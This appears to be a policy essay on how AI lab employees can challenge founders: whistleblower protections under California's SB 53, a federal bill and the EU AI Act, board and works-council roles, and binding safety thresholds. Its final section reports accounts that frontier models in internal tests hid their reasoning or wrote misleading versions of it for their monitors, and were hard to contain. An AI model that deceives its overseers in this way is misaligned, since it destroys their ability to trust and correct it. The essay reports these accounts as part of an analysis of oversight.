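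The 2023 letter that helped bring Altman back had fewer signatures than *Pacing the Frontier*, but its signers made one clear demand and could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Google employees also made a clear demand in 2026, when 600 of them opposed classified military work, but the company signed the contract anyway. These are only three cases, but they suggest that the number of signatures matters less than what the signers will do if the company refuses.

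Employees can also put pressure on a lab by alarming politicians. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a Semafor report that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill, in large part because of his resignation. Passing a law is a slow way to stop a launch, but a law can apply to every American lab, which could weaken the usual argument that one company can't slow down alone.

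### A seat at the table

The Brookings essay suggests giving staff a permanent role, so that they don't have to start a campaign each time they object. They could elect a representative to the board or form a works council, a body of elected employees who advise executives. German law also requires an employer to consult the works council before dismissing anyone, and a dismissal without that consultation is invalid. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to explain its decision to a council before it fired three safety researchers in October. However, US labor law restricts councils that a company sets up itself.

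A director elected by employees could have warned OpenAI's board in 2023 how staff would react to Altman's firing, and employees might have believed that director's explanation for it. But staff who admire their chief executive may elect someone who also admires him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return, so their representative might well have voted against firing him. An elected seat gives power to the majority, and people with safety objections are often in the minority.

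### California's protections and their gaps

SB 53, which became law in California in September 2025, includes protections specifically for whistleblowers at AI companies. It applies to developers that use very large amounts of computing power to train a model, and has stricter rules for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The California Legislature barred these companies from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right.

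If the company fires her and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. That would help employees in disputes where outsiders can't tell a genuine breach of policy from a pretext. When deciding whether to intervene before the trial, the judge must also consider whether the company's action would discourage other employees from using their rights.

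Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but can withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. The board could therefore see a complaint about the chief executive before the chief executive does.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law's protections. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Courts might decide that this includes everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified. Contractors aren't covered, even though labs often use them to test models.

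The danger must also be a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an AI that commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control. A model that helps a person carry out a huge cyberattack might therefore fall outside the definition. An employee would have to estimate all this in advance, for a technology that its makers can't reliably predict. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes some of the law's weakness to late amendments that narrowed who was eligible.

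Reporting a broken rule is easier because every employee who does so is protected. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published safety framework or to make materially false statements about following it. An employee who sees her company skip a promised test can now report it without having to argue that the omission could kill 50 people. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, its employees could no longer report a failure to pause as a broken promise.

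LawAI also doubts that the people who receive these reports can do much with them. California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in that much about every ten minutes. Violating its own framework could cost it $1 million, which is less than 18 hours' revenue. An employee's lawsuit is probably the bigger deterrent.

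SB 53's new protections apply only to disclosures made to recipients the law lists, so they don't cover a post on X, an interview with a journalist, or a document sent to an outside evaluator such as METR. Much of the dissent that became public in 2026 took one of these forms. Employees may have used the official channels too, but outsiders would be unlikely to know.

### Federal and European rules

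The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees across the United States. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. Both versions were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them on August 20.

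Under the bill, an employee would need to reasonably believe that there was a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal law has used this standard for government workers for decades, and courts haven't required an imminent catastrophe. The bill would protect reports made inside the company as well as outside it, and stop employers from making staff agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration.

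Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her, because she would have been predicting a danger rather than reporting a crime. The bill would protect her, but because it is an employment law, it would not give the government any new power to stop the model.

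The European Union's AI Office has more of that power. It started enforcing the EU's AI Act on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue (about 11 days' worth), whichever is higher.

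The AI Office has an encrypted tool for whistleblowers. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That timetable is reasonable for an investigation, but an engineer worried about next week's launch may not get an answer in time.

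| Rules | Status | Who has protection | What they can report | What the recipient can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees, but only some for dangers that break no law | Legal violations and catastrophic risks | Little, unless the company broke a law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposal as of August 2026 | Employees, and contractors in the defense-bill version | Legal violations and substantial, specific dangers | Nothing new |
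| EU rules | In force since August 2, 2026 | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Inspect models, order changes, impose fines |

EU protection against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act violations since the same date, but some member states may be slow to implement it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Most OpenAI and Anthropic employees work in the United States. AIWI, which advises AI insiders considering reporting a concern, says US-based staff who contact the AI Office may be protected under an American program for reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission. That protection requires a separate procedure, and AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer first.

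### Policies on paper

Labs also have their own reporting rules. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. It also promised protection from retaliation and a way to take a report to the board if it concerned that executive's conduct. Coxon wasn't complaining about broken rules, so this process didn't cover the complaint.

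*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' published safety frameworks in 2025. The researchers drew 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then looked for passages in each framework that met them. OpenAI's framework scored 25% for speak-up culture.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to Anthropic's 34%, with a median of 18%. Governance had the most room for easy improvement. The median company scored 20% in that category, but a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

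The researchers acknowledged that documents may not reflect what companies do, and that they were checking whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. A company could score full marks for speak-up culture even if half its staff had never heard of the reporting channel, or if others avoided it because of what happened to the last person who used it. Another company might have a poor document but a head of safety whom everyone trusts.

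Working backward from known problems would reveal more about whether a reporting channel works than counting reports, since a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the system. After an incident, an investigator could ask who knew about the fault beforehand and whether any of them reported it. If ten people knew and none of them reported it, the channel failed, however well the policy described it. The investigator could also check whether people who had used the channel still worked there two years later.

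From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports he has reviewed from covered employees. The summary will leave out complaints that never left the company, so a small number of reports could mean either that employees had few concerns or that they didn't raise them outside the company.

### Measures that could constrain a founder

Laws against retaliation make it safer for employees to tell a founder he is wrong, but he can still ignore the warning. If he does, it will be acted on only if someone else knows about it, has the power to overrule him, and is willing to do so.

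OpenAI's directors had the power to act on objections in 2023 but relied on two executives for most of their evidence. SB 53's quarterly reports would give a board another source, although a warning that just missed one report could wait almost three months for the next. Directors who could question safety staff without asking the chief executive would learn more, and learn it sooner. They might still trust the chief executive over critics, as George Shultz trusted Elizabeth Holmes at Theranos. Independent information helps most when some directors have no personal tie to the founder.

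Outside evaluators are less likely to have such a tie, and they can check an employee's claims. They are much better able to settle a factual dispute, such as whether a model hides its reasoning, than to decide whether a lab should be in the race at all. The company can ask them to leave if they are there only at its invitation.

The government has begun to make such invitations mandatory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors have a reason to soften their criticism when the company chooses and pays them. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

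A binding threshold constrains a founder most directly, because it fixes the conditions for stopping before he has a launch to defend. If a company must stop whenever a model fails a particular test, an employee only has to produce the result, rather than convince anyone that her judgment is better than the founder's. This should matter most where staff credit the founder with unusual foresight.

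Companies rarely set such firm thresholds for themselves. The 2025 scoring study found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who made the final decision. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could slip at every company at once. Even a firm threshold covers only dangers that somebody thought to measure.

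Congress could take the decision away from the companies by letting the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would do this, including the SAFE AI Act, which would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models improve. The act has only one Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

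A legal threshold with independent testing looks the most promising of these measures, because the founder cannot rewrite the rule or control the evidence. But it would depend heavily on the officials in charge, who may admire a famous founder as much as his employees do.

### Models that may never leave the building

In November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. Sources told Mills that these models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher warned that if models become smarter than people, they will "be able to trick us successfully".

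Staff were also debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the companies. This would prevent some misuse, but customers and independent researchers can't find faults in a model they have never used, so employees would be almost the only people able to object. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the developers write those summaries themselves.

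Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. This is surprising, because those leaders discuss the risks constantly. Altman had just called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Amodei had spent the autumn calling for a slower pace. The employees may have meant that executives understand the danger in general but haven't absorbed the latest test results. If so, better information would help. But if they meant that executives fully understand the danger and carry on anyway, only someone with the power to stop them would make a difference.

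OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited pretraining delays for a recent model, which support the last claim. In both replies, though, the company still decides whether to hold back.
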